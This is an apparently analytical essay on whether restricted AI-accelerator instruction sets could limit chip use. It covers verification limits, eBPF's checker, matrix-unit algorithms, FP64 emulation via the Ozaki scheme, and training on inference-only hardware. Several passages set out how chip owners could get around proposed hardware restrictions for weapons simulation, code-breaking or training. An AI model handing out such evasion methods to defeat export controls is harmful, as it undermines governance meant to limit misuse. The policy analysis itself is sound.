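The reason is that such a procedure could also be used to tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. For example, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program ever outputs the number 7. To find out whether a program *P* halts, we could apply the procedure to a new program that runs *P*, discards its output and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 if and only if *P* halts.

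Rice's theorem applies only to the answers a program gives, not to the steps it takes to reach them. *Rice's theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, points out that anyone can determine whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. The theorem also allows for a cautious checker that accepts only programs it can analyse, and so rejects some harmless ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite circuit, because an inspector could in principle try every input. In practice, there may be far too many inputs to try. A single input to the TPU layer described earlier has 512 one-byte values, or 4,096 bits, so there are about 10¹²³³ possible inputs.

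Cleverer methods can often avoid trying every input, but probably not for every circuit. In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, Borchert and Stephan (1996) proved that any question about how many inputs make a circuit output 1 is at least as hard as every problem in a class called UP, unless the question has the same answer for all circuits. A problem in UP has at most one solution, which is easy to check but may be hard to find. For example, nobody knows a fast way to split a large number into its prime factors on an ordinary computer.

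In *Rice-Like Theorems for Automata Networks*, Gamard, Guillon and colleagues found something similar for finite networks of simple units. The units update one another step by step, much as a host might keep feeding an accelerator's results back into it. Any fixed question about the network's behaviour stated in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is either trivial to answer or at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

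These results describe worst cases, which an inspector may never meet. Meyer and Ritchie similarly note that no perfect method exists for improving programs automatically, but that this hardly hinders people who want to improve large classes of common programs. An inspector might well manage to prove that a small circuit never outputs a number above 100, though proving this for a neural network with billions of weights is much harder.

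The weights of a programmable accelerator also complicate the question. They make the chip resemble what Wolfram calls a universal circuit, in which part of the input selects the function that the circuit applies to the rest. Even fixing the weights may not settle the question, because a language model can follow instructions in its input.

Even if the inspector knew the exact function, they could not tell from it what the function is used for. The satellite-picture model mentioned earlier gives road planners and air forces the same results, so the inspector could not distinguish the two uses by examining the circuit, even with unlimited computing power. The inspector would need to know who is using the chip and what they do with the results.

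### What Linux's checker guarantees

Linux's eBPF is a working example of a restricted language with a checker. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to change how it behaves without replacing it. A bad program there could crash the machine or leak secret data, so a checker called the verifier examines every program before it runs.

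The checker follows each path through the program and tracks the values each register might hold. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a register with a value between 10 and 30. If the program tests whether the value is above 20, the checker examines one path with values from 10 to 20 and another with values from 21 to 30. The checker rejects programs that might never end, that read memory before it has been written, or that reach outside the data they may use. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* adds that a program has only 512 bytes of stack, its temporary working memory, and can call only the kernel functions listed for its program type.

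As Corbet (2021) recounts in *A different approach to BPF loops*, BPF's developers first banned loops because a program that only moves forward must end. Programmers found this too restrictive, and in 2019 the developers allowed loops if the checker could establish that they would stop. The checker simulates loops one repetition at a time, up to a limit of a million instructions. A loop of 1,000 instructions that runs 1,000 times reaches this limit, so some safe programs fail the check.

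The developers then found ways to make the proof easier or avoid it. One was to put the loop in the kernel and have the program supply only the code to repeat. Corbet reports that this cut the checking time for one program from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds, and eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* puts the maximum at about 8 million repetitions. The Linux news site LWN describes another method, which counts repetitions while the program runs and forces the program out of the loop at a similar maximum, so nobody has to prove in advance that the loop ends.

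Ordinary loops are still hard to check in 2026. In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, Zingerman (2026) tested a method that tries to analyse all of a loop's repetitions at once. Of 382 complex programs, 89 needed less than half as much checking as before. But 38 programs in the full test set of about 6,700 passed the old checker and failed the new one.

eBPF also shows how a restriction can hold for each program and fail for the system as a whole. The security company Trail of Bits wrote in *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) that eBPF is deliberately not Turing-complete. Isovalent, which makes networking software based on eBPF, has since claimed that it is. The company's engineers used it to run the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid that is itself universal. Each round is a short program that the checker approves. Before it ends, the program sets a timer in the kernel,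 which starts the next round. Every run halts, as Trail of Bits' description implies, but the kernel provides a loop that can go on forever. It plays the same role as an accelerator's host.

Programmers can also get around the checker's size limit by splitting a long program into shorter ones that start one another. The checker examines each one separately, and according to Isovalent, at most 31 handovers can happen in a row. Limiting the length of each job on an accelerator would likewise require limiting how many jobs the host can send.

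The checker does not consider why someone wrote a program. iximiuz Labs' *eBPF Verifier* explains that "safe" here means the program won't crash the system, and has nothing to do with cybersecurity. A program that blocks network traffic from a list of addresses can pass whether the addresses belong to hackers or to a government's critics.

### The case for the restriction

The best argument for removing branches and loops is that an inspector could determine exactly how much a job computes, how much memory it uses and where its data goes. In the earlier example of a layer on the first TPU, the two Matrix Multiply instructions keep the matrix unit busy for 400 clock cycles, whatever the data. The job reads 102,400 bytes of examples and 131,072 bytes of weights, and returns 51,200 bytes of results to the host. The inspector can work all this out from seven instructions, without running them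 or seeing the weights.

On a GPU, the same figures can depend on the data, and for some programs no analysis can determine them. The inspector still knows the GPU's top speed, and therefore the most it can compute in a day, but can infer little from this about what it actually did. With a fixed sequence of instructions, the inspector could compare the time the owner's declared jobs take with the time available. If those jobs account for only 40% of a chip's working cycles, the inspector can ask about the other 60%. This comparison requires an instruction record that the owner cannot falsify.

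Manufacturers could also build the limit into the chip, for example with a counter, similar to the one in Linux, that stops the chip after an agreed number of instructions. The counter would work regardless of what the chip was computing, so rewriting a forbidden task as matrix multiplication would not get around it. It would restrict large jobs and allow small ones, whether or not they were harmful.

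## What can a matrix multiplier compute besides neural networks?

A chip that could only multiply its inputs by fixed matrices would be very limited, however long its programs were. Suppose it multiplies a row of inputs *x* by a matrix *A*, and the result by another matrix *B*. Since (*xA*)*B* equals *x*(*AB*), a programmer could multiply *A* by *B* in advance and get the same answer in one step. A thousand matrices can be combined into one in the same way.

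One matrix cannot even compute AND, the logical operation that gives 1 if two bits are both 1 and gives 0 otherwise. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, perhaps with a constant added, so for two bits it has the form *f*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by* + *c*. Every function of this form satisfies

$$f(1,1)=f(1,0)+f(0,1)-f(0,0)$$

For AND, the left side would have to be 1, but the right side is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.

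No choice of weights or amount of time can get around this limit. But a chip with this limit would be useless for AI, because the layers of a neural network would also collapse into one matrix. Every AI accelerator therefore needs some nonlinear step, on the chip or on the host.

### Logic gates from ReLU

ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is enough to remove the limit. For two bits *x* and *y*,

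$$x\ \text{AND}\ y=\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

$$x\ \text{XOR}\ y=\text{ReLU}(x+y)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. If both are 1, the second formula gives 2 − 2 = 0. NOT is 1 − *x*. AND and NOT are enough to build any logic circuit, so matrix products and ReLU can compute any function of a fixed number of bits.

Take the circuit that adds one column of two binary numbers. It receives a bit from each number and a carry from the previous column, and it produces one digit of the answer and a carry for the next column. Let *s* be the total of the three input bits. Then the digit is ReLU(*s*) − 2 ReLU(*s* − 1) + 2 ReLU(*s* − 2), and the new carry is ReLU(*s* − 1) − ReLU(*s* − 2):

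| *s* | ReLU(*s*) | ReLU(*s* − 1) | ReLU(*s* − 2) | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Written as a neural network, this adder has two layers. The first turns four inputs (the three bits and a constant 1) into three sums, which takes 12 multiplications. The second turns the three ReLU results into two outputs, which takes another six. An ordinary chip does the same addition with about five logic gates and no multiplications.

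The waste is much greater on a real matrix unit. In the first TPU, every row of numbers goes through all 65,536 multipliers, so the two layers take 131,072 multiplications, of which 131,054 are wasted. A programmer could fit 64 adders side by side in the same matrix, but more than 99% of the multiplications would still be by the zeros that separate the adders.

Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 of these adders in succession, because each column needs the carry from the one before. Even if moving the bits into place took no time, a fully packed TPU would complete only one such addition per clock cycle on average. A single core of an ordinary processor can do at least that with one small circuit, so running a spreadsheet or a database this way makes no sense when the host is available. Matrix units are useful for other work when the task already consists mostly of sums and products.

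Removing ReLU from the chip would not necessarily restore the strict limit. The argument about collapsing matrices assumes that one of the two matrices in each multiplication is fixed in advance. If software can put calculated results in both matrices, the chip can multiply the row (1, *x*) by the column (1, −*y*) to get 1 − *xy*. When *x* and *y* are bits, this is NAND, which is enough to build any logic circuit. Attention in transformers multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, so an instruction set that can run today's language models can also implement any logic gate.

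### A model of what matrix units speed up

To find out which other tasks could benefit from matrix units, Chowdhury, Silvestri and Vella (2019), in *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units*, described an idealised computer. It is an ordinary processor with a matrix unit attached. The unit holds a square matrix with √*m* rows and √*m* columns, and multiplies *n* rows of data by it in a time proportional to

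$$n\sqrt{m}+\ell$$

The first term is the time needed to read and write *n* rows of √*m* numbers. The multiplications add nothing to it, because the circuits do them all in parallel. The second term, ℓ, is the fixed time needed to start the unit, which slows programs that call it often for small jobs. Chowdhury and colleagues set √*m* at 256 for the first TPU and at 16 for the V100.

One of their theorems concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Engineers use it in radar and image processing, and physicists use it to solve equations. By definition, the transform of *n* numbers is a multiplication by an *n* × *n* matrix, but a well-known shortcut called the Cooley–Tukey algorithm needs only about *n* log₂ *n* steps. The version for matrix units works as follows:

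1. The program writes the *n* numbers into a grid with √*m* rows.
2. The matrix unit transforms every column of the grid in a single call, because all the columns need the same √*m* × √*m* matrix.
3. The processor multiplies each entry by a factor that depends on its position.
4. The matrix unit transforms the rows. If a row is too long for it, the program divides the row into a smaller grid and starts again.

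By the theorem, this takes time of order (*n* + ℓ) log*ₘ* *n*. If ℓ is small, and ignoring constants, this is faster than *n* log₂ *n* by a factor of log₂ *m*, which is 8 for the V100 and 16 for the first TPU. Two rounds are enough for 65,536 numbers on a 256-wide matrix unit. They take 33.6 million multiplications, 64 times as many as the usual shortcut, which takes about half a million. The matrix unit can still finish first because it does so many multiplications at once.

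The model leaves out numerical precision, which would be a serious problem on the first TPU because it used 8-bit numbers. The model also includes a complete ordinary processor to rearrange the grid and do everything else that isn't a matrix product. On an accelerator without such a processor, the host would have to do this work, and ℓ could become large.

Chowdhury and colleagues give similar algorithms for solving systems of linear equations, multiplying very long whole numbers and finding connections in a network. To find connections between towns, for example, the program starts with a grid that has a 1 wherever a road runs directly from one town to another. Multiplying the grid by itself counts the routes made up of exactly two roads. The program can then replace every count above 1 with 1, and repeat both steps to find longer routes.

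A matrix multiplier can also run some physical simulations. To simulate heat spreading through a metal plate, a program divides the plate into cells and repeatedly replaces each cell's temperature with a weighted sum of its own temperature and its neighbours'. Each step is a matrix multiplication, and successive matrices can be combined into one. Ten small time steps then become one large step, in which each cell depends on the 21 by 21 block of cells around it. This shortcut fails for most fluid-flow problems because their equations multiply unknown quantities by one another, so the steps can't be combined.

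### Encryption and code-breaking

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data that it cannot read. Much of the work is multiplying very long polynomials, which programmers usually do with a kind of Fourier transform that uses whole numbers and remainders. The same grid method turns this transform into matrix products. The whole numbers are too long for an 8-bit matrix unit, so the programmer has to split them into pieces.

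Code-breakers could use matrix units too. Several newer encryption schemes depend on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attack called sieving keeps a huge list of vectors and looks for pairs that lie close together, because subtracting one from the other gives a shorter vector. To test a pair, the attacker multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

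Testing every pair in the list is therefore one large matrix multiplication. For 65,536 vectors with 128 entries each, it takes 1.1 trillion operations, which the V100's matrix units could do in about nine milliseconds at top speed. Low precision is good enough for a first test, since an ordinary processor can recheck the few promising pairs. Attacks on real encryption need far longer lists, and memory may become the limit before computing speed does. But a government that wants to sell AI chips useless for code-breaking could not exclude the central step of this attack without also excluding neural networks.

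### Sums, running sums and sorting

Many programs add up a list or keep a running total. A processor does this with one addition after another, but both tasks can also be written as matrix multiplications. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2019) did this for the V100's matrix units in *Accelerating Reduction and Scan Using Tensor Core Units*.

For a sum, the program multiplies the numbers by a matrix whose first row contains only ones. A running sum takes three multiplications. Suppose the list is 3, 1, 4, 2, and the program writes it in a grid with two rows. It first multiplies the grid by a triangle of ones, which gives a running sum within each row:

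$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row still lacks the total of the first. The other two multiplications calculate this total and copy it across the row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two results gives 3, 4, 8, 10, the running sums of the list. On the V100, the same three multiplications handle 256 numbers in a sixteen-by-sixteen grid.

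Adding up 256 numbers takes 255 additions, but the method of Dakkak and colleagues uses two matrix products with 4,096 multiplications each, so most of the arithmetic is unnecessary. They calculated that it should still take 64 clock cycles, compared with 256 for the usual method. In their tests, the matrix units were up to 100 times faster at adding up many short lists and up to three times faster at running sums of short lists. For long lists, they were about as fast as the best existing software, because fetching numbers from memory limited the speed.

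The factor of 100 is partly due to the standard library routine handling short lists badly. The advantage was smaller against routines better suited to short lists. Carrasco and colleagues had predicted a speedup of 6.4 for sums on sixteen-by-sixteen matrices. In *GPU Tensor Cores for fast Arithmetic Reductions* (2020), Navarro, Carrasco and colleagues tested an improved version and measured a speedup of about 3.2.

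Running sums also help with sorting. Radix sort goes through the numbers' binary digits, starting with the lowest. For each digit, it moves the numbers with a 0 in that position in front of those with a 1, and otherwise keeps their order. To find a number's new place, the program counts how many numbers before it have the same digit, which is a running sum of zeros and ones. After 16 rounds, a list of 16-bit numbers is in order.

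Wróblewski, Gottardo and Zouzias (2025), in *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators*, tried this on Huawei's 910B4 AI accelerator. A single matrix unit, with help from a vector unit, computed running sums 5 to 9.6 times faster than the vector unit did alone. For lists of more than 525,000 numbers, their radix sort was 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than the existing routine. They also tried to speed up the selection of the largest numbers in a list, which language models use to choose the next token, but found no improvement when selecting 4,096 or fewer.

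This radix sort needs more than matrix products. After the matrix unit has counted the zeros and ones, the vector unit uses a special instruction to collect the numbers with a given digit. A restricted chip without this instruction could still sort. For two numbers *a* and *b*, *a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*) is the smaller and *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) is the larger, and a fixed series of such comparisons will sort any list. One standard series takes 190 rounds for 524,288 numbers, compared with 16 for radix sort, so sorting would be slower.

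### High precision from low-precision parts

Most scientific programs use 64-bit floating-point numbers, known as FP64 or double precision, which keep 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Neural networks need far fewer, and AI chips increasingly work with 8 bits or even 4. But programmers can combine many low-precision matrix products into one precise product, using a method called the Ozaki scheme after one of its inventors. A limit on precision, like the one in the draft treaty mentioned earlier, might therefore not stop people from using AI chips for weapons simulation.

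Suppose a chip can multiply only one-digit numbers, although it can add up the results exactly. We want to calculate 47 × 63 + 82 × 15, which could be one entry of a matrix product. We split each number into tens and units, and do four small calculations:

| Left part | Right part | Calculation | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens: 4, 8 | Tens: 6, 1 | 4×6 + 8×1 = 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
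| Tens: 4, 8 | Units: 3, 5 | 4×3 + 8×5 = 52 | 10 | 520 |
| Units: 7, 2 | Tens: 6, 1 | 7×6 + 2×1 = 44 | 10 | 440 |
| Units: 7, 2 | Units: 3, 5 | 7×3 + 2×5 = 31 | 1 | 31 |

The results add up to 4,191, which is the exact answer. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, a 2025 paper on the scheme, also explains the method for a single row and column before extending it to whole matrices.

On a real chip, the program first scales each row of the left matrix and each column of the right one by a power of two to bring their entries into a common range. It then cuts every number into slices of about seven bits, which fit into signed 8-bit integers. The matrix unit multiplies the slices and adds up the products as 32-bit integers, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes. Each sum can hold about 131,000 products before it can overflow, so the unit doesn't need to round anything.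 The program then shifts each result to its proper place and adds the results together.

*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that double precision takes seven or eight slices. This requires up to 64 matrix products in place of one, although the program can omit some that are too small to affect the answer.

A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer products because it uses remainders instead of slices. In the example above, we could do the calculation three times, keeping only the remainders after division by 13, 17 and 19. For 13, the numbers 47, 82, 63 and 15 become 8, 4, 11 and 2. Then 8×11 + 4×2 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 5. The same procedure gives 9 for 17 and 11 for 19. The only whole number from 0 to 4,198 with these three remainders is 4,191, so that is the answer. Świrydowicz and colleagues say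 that double precision on 8-bit whole-number units needs 15 or 16 divisors, and therefore 15 or 16 matrix products.

Whether this saves time depends on how much faster the chip is at low precision. On Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU, the 8-bit units can in theory do 112.5 operations in the time the FP64 circuits take to do one. With 16 products to calculate, emulation could be at most seven times faster than the FP64 circuits. Świrydowicz and colleagues found it 3.65 times faster for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. For matrices with only 384 rows and columns, the preparation took so long that emulation ran at 3% of the speed of the FP64 circuits.

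A related product, the GB300, is close to a real test of limits on precision. Nvidia gave it so little FP64 circuitry that it managed only 1.1 trillion double-precision operations per second in the tests, compared with about 36 trillion for the B200. Emulating double precision on its 8-bit integer units, which are also slow, reached only 9 trillion. But emulation on its 8-bit floating-point units reached 74 trillion on the largest matrices, about twice the B200's rate with FP64 circuitry.

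Lower precision would make emulation slower but probably wouldn't prevent it. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) applies the method to 4-bit numbers. If each slice held only three binary digits, double precision would need 18 slices and up to 324 products instead of 64. That is about five times as much work, but the 4-bit units may be faster than the 8-bit ones.

Nvidia now treats emulation as a normal feature of its chips. Świrydowicz and colleagues report that the company lists 33 trillion FP64 operations per second in general for Rubin, its newest data-centre GPU, and 200 trillion for emulated matrix products. Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes software that examines the matrices, chooses how much precision to emulate, and uses the FP64 circuits instead if emulation would not help. Nvidia's quantum-chemistry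 library, cuEST, also relies on emulated products. A similar method, which builds 32-bit products from 16-bit ones, made matrix products 2.4 times faster in a weather-forecasting library.

Emulation can take much more memory. Multiplying two matrices with 40,960 rows and columns each normally takes 37.5 gigabytes, but Świrydowicz and colleagues found that Ozaki-II needed 100 to 120. Emulation can also give wrong answers when the numbers in a row differ enormously in size, because bringing them into a common range cuts digits off the small ones. In one test, they multiplied some columns of the left matrix by large powers of two and divided the matching rows of the right matrix by the same amounts, which should not change the product. The FP64 circuits gave the same answer, but the emulated result eventually became badly wrong. Using more slices would solve this but take more time. Argonne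 National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to work out when emulation is safe and when data with such a wide range make it too slow.

### What stays slow

The table gives the measured speed of programs that use the matrix units, relative to another method on the same chip, so a factor of 2 means twice as fast. These factors don't measure how much a restricted chip would slow programs down, because all these chips also had flexible circuits to prepare the data.

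| Task | Chip | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of many short lists | Nvidia V100 | Up to 100 | Dakkak and colleagues |
| Running sums of short lists | Nvidia V100 | Up to 3 | Dakkak and colleagues |
| Sums of long lists | Nvidia V100 | About 1 | Dakkak and colleagues |
| Sums, chained method | Nvidia GPUs | About 3.2 | Navarro and colleagues |
| Running sums, one core | Huawei 910B4 | 5 to 9.6 | Wróblewski and colleagues |
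| Sorting over 525,000 numbers | Huawei 910B4 | 1.3 to 3.3 | Wróblewski and colleagues |
| 32-bit matrix products in weather forecasting | Nvidia GPU | 2.4 | NVIDIA |
| FP64 matrix products, 16 divisors | AMD MI355X | 0.10 (size 384) to 2.12 (size 40,960) | Świrydowicz and colleagues |
| FP64 matrix products, 16 divisors | Nvidia B200 | 0.03 (size 384) to 3.65 (size 16,384) | Świrydowicz and colleagues |
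| FP64 matrix products, 12 divisors | Nvidia GB300 | 0.80 (size 384) to 67 (size 32,768) | Świrydowicz and colleagues |

The factor of 67 is so high mainly because the GB300's FP64 circuits are so slow.

Large matrix products are also a small part of scientific computing. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 programs and benchmarks, including simulations of neutrons, fluids and molecules. Ten spent little of their time on double-precision (FP64) matrix products, and the researchers estimate that emulation could help less than 10% of scientific computing. They work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia and plans to sell a chip with strong FP64 circuits, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their sample also leaves out quantum chemistry, for which Nvidia wrote cuEST. But their explanation is convincing, because many simulations spend their time on steps that nobody can turn into large,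 dense matrix products.

Memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck. To add two long lists of FP64 numbers, a chip reads 16 bytes and writes 8 for every addition. Rubin can move 22 trillion bytes per second, which is enough for about 0.9 trillion additions per second, less than 3% of what its FP64 circuits can do. Neither faster matrix units nor a moderate limit on precision would affect such a program.

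Other programs are irregular. A simulation of neutrons in a reactor follows each particle along a random path and looks up data at unpredictable addresses. Without branches and calculated addresses, the chip would have to work through many possibilities that never occur, with the heavy overhead described earlier for branches and table lookups. Weapons designers also simulate neutrons and the flow of materials under extreme pressure, so a government that wants to restrict them has reason to care about these programs.

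Cutting FP64 circuitry could slow these programs considerably. If arithmetic is the bottleneck and the programmer can't use the matrix units, a double-precision job could take up to about 33 times longer on the GB300 than on the B200. NVIDIA's *Emulation and Mixed Precision in cuEST* describes a partial remedy, which is to store a number as a pair of 32-bit ones. This gives about 47 binary digits and works for calculations other than matrix products. A restricted instruction set could go further and leave out most 32-bit arithmetic and all calculated addresses. It would be enough for the chip to run weapons simulations no faster than the ordinary processors the buyer already has.

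Scientists may be able to avoid some of the irregular work by training a neural network on the results of a conventional simulation, then using it to predict the results of new ones. Świrydowicz and colleagues suggest that such networks could replace some of the most expensive parts of scientific programs, with a conventional calculation to correct their errors. Scientists would still have to run the original simulations, and the predictions may be unreliable in conditions those simulations did not cover. But once trained, the network needs the same instructions as any other neural network, so a chip designed to allow AI and exclude scientific computing would run it at full speed.

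## Can an instruction set allow inference and prevent training?

Almost all developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the output to calculate how each weight affects the error. These backward steps are mostly matrix multiplications, as inference is, so an instruction set can't easily allow inference and prevent training.

### Three products of the same size

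Take a layer that multiplies a matrix of inputs *X* by a matrix of weights *W* to get *Y* = *XW*. Each row of *X* is one token. Working backwards, the computer has already found a matrix d*Y*, whose entries are the rates at which the error changes as each entry of *Y* rises. It then calculates

$$dW=X^{\mathsf T}\,dY\qquad\qquad dX=dY\,W^{\mathsf T}$$

The raised T stands for the transpose, which turns rows into columns. The program uses d*W* to adjust the weights. It passes d*X* to the previous layer as that layer's d*Y*.

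Both formulas follow from how a weight affects the outputs. The weight in row *i* and column *j* multiplies input *i* of every token and adds the result to output *j*. If the weight rises slightly, output *j* of each token rises by that amount times the token's input *i*. To find the effect on the error, we multiply each token's input *i* by its entry in column *j* of d*Y* and add the products. This sum is row *i* of *X*ᵀ times column *j* of d*Y*. The same argument gives the formula for d*X*, with a sum over outputs instead of tokens.

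For example, take two tokens with two inputs each:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\quad Y=XW=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\5&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{Target}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

If the error is half the sum of the squared differences, it is (1 + 0 + 0 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and d*Y* is simply *Y* minus the target:

$$dY=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\quad dW=X^{\mathsf T}dY=\begin{pmatrix}1&-6\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}\quad dX=dY\,W^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

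Subtracting a tenth of d*W* from the weights gives 0.9 and 0.6 in the first row and 1.8 and 1.2 in the second. With these weights the error is 0.75.

Each of the three products takes eight multiplications. In general, a product takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count. Inference needs only the first product, so it takes 2 operations per weight per token, while training takes 6. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token for inference and 42 billion for training. This rule of thumb leaves out attention.

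The remaining steps of backpropagation are no harder to express. To go backwards through ReLU, the program uses the earlier formula for choosing between two results, keeping the entries of d*Y* where the output was positive and replacing the others with zero. Adjusting the weights takes a weighted sum of two matrices. Inference already uses transposes, because attention compares tokens by multiplying one calculated matrix by the transpose of another.

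Scher and Thiergart conclude that a software rule to block backpropagation "may be impossible" because backpropagation is mathematically so similar to permitted operations. They note that some inference chips lack operations for the backward pass, but they expect a highly competent cheater to get around this by approximating those operations or moving them to other chips.

Programmers have already trained models on a data-centre chip designed mainly for inference. The programmer Chaim Rand used ordinary backpropagation to train a small image-recognition model on an Inferentia2 server, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises for running large models. In Rand's *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, the training speed rises from 252 to 1,093 images per second after changes to the number format, the batch size and the way the host copies data. He used random images, so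 the test measures only training speed. A verifier who had measured the first version would have overestimated the slowdown by a factor of four. PyTorch's *High performance Llama 2 deployments with AWS Inferentia2 using TorchServe* says that these servers support both training and inference of Meta's Llama 2 language models.

### What a designer could remove

Training and inference use the same arithmetic, so a designer would have to remove something else that training relies on. The five main candidates are writable weights, transposed reads, memory for intermediate values, fast links between chips, and high precision.

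Training changes the weights after every step, whereas inference does not change them. But the owner of a programmable chip has to be able to load a model, and could load updated weights after each training step. If a step for a model with 7 gigabytes of weights processes a million tokens at 400 trillion operations per second, it takes 105 seconds. If loading the weights takes 0.14 seconds, reloading them after each step adds about 0.1% to the training time.

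A manufacturer could limit how often the chip accepts new weights. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) trained a language model with 370 million weights in 50,500 steps, which would take nearly six years at one reload an hour. However, a chip that runs attention can multiply two matrices of calculated data, so its owner could send the weights in as data and bypass the official loading method. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for changes to the weights in memory, but say it is unclear how to implement this or how reliable it would be.

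Apple's Neural Engine, an accelerator in its phones and computers, comes close to having unwritable weights, because Apple's software fixes them when it compiles a program. Apple offers no way to train on it, but *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports using it to train a language model with 110 million weights for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. Replacing the weights took 37% of the time. The accelerator ran at about 0.66 trillion operations per second, against a measured maximum of about 19 trillion. The ordinary processor calculated d*W* and adjusted the weights. Kumaresan doesn't claim the result was a useful model, but this was one developer's project on undocumented hardware, so a state could probably do much better.

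Some chips cannot read a matrix in transposed order. *QScheduler* (2026) says that many inference accelerators in small devices don't fully support the transposed operations that backpropagation needs. The owner can work around this by having the host store a second, transposed copy of the weights, which the chip would treat as another layer.

Zheng and colleagues did not need the second copy. On the accelerators in two Qualcomm phone platforms, whose software offers only the forward product, they calculated d*X* from the weights already stored there for inference. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, and ran the adapters themselves on the phone's main processor. An update takes hours, but they report that the adapters were nearly as accurate as ones trained on GPUs.

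The other backward product, *X*ᵀ·d*Y*, would even suit the first TPU's matrix unit. The owner could load d*Y* as if it were weights and pass *X*ᵀ through as data. If each token has 4,096 inputs, 4,096 rows go through each tile. That takes about 6 microseconds, while fetching the tile from memory takes 1.9, so the matrix unit would spend less time waiting than in the earlier inference example, which had only 200 rows. The host would first have to copy d*Y* into the weight memory, and the chip's 8-bit numbers would be a more serious obstacle.

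Backpropagation also reuses every layer's inputs during the backward pass, so the computer must keep them in memory. Adam, the usual method of adjusting weights, requires it to keep two more numbers for each weight. According to *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024), training all the weights of one 13-billion-weight model with Adam takes 12 times as much memory as inference. Limiting a chip's memory would therefore seem to prevent training.

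But the owner can use less memory by doing more arithmetic. The computer can store only the input to each large block of layers and recalculate the other intermediate results when it needs them, as Zheng and colleagues do. The recalculation amounts to one more forward pass, which raises the arithmetic from 6 operations per weight per token to 8, so training takes a third longer.

Inference also needs a lot of memory. For a transformer of width 4,096 with 16-bit numbers, the input to one layer takes 8,192 bytes per token. In the original form of attention, the same layer stores 16,384 bytes per token during inference so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. Newer models store less, but a chip that can handle long conversations still has room for much of what training must keep. The host or other chips can hold the numbers that the Adam optimizer needs.

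Large training runs also need fast links, because many chips share the work and have to combine their results. For a model with 7 billion weights, d*W* takes up 14 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Slow links would hamper this just as much on a fully programmable chip. Scher and Thiergart mention the more specific idea of letting data flow only from the chips that hold the early layers to those that hold the later ones, so that backpropagation could not send d*X* back. They think this would probably require custom networking equipment, and don't know how easily an owner could defeat it.

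### Training with four bits

The fifth candidate is high precision. Training adds up many tiny adjustments, which low-precision numbers can lose, while a finished model often works well with rounded weights.

Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they rounded the weights of a 4-billion-weight model to the 8-bit format that the phone uses for inference. The errors in the gradients (the d*W* of the adapters) rose well above those with 16-bit weights, and a 4-bit format made the gradients useless. In the accelerator's 16-bit results, small gradients also became zero and large sums overflowed. They overcame these problems by keeping the most sensitive weights in 16 bits and multiplying each row of d*Y* by a power of two to bring it into range.

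Those 4-bit weights came from a method intended for inference. Researchers have since developed methods for training with 4-bit matrix products from the start. Much of this work uses NVFP4, an Nvidia format in which each number has 4 bits and each small block of numbers shares a scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's method for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

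These methods rely partly on random rounding. If the format can hold 2 and 3 but nothing in between, the program rounds a gradient of 2.3 to 2 seven times out of ten and to 3 three times out of ten, so the rounded values average out to 2.3. The methods also keep some steps in higher precision, such as adding the adjustments to a master copy of the weights. If the chip were restricted, the host could do those steps.

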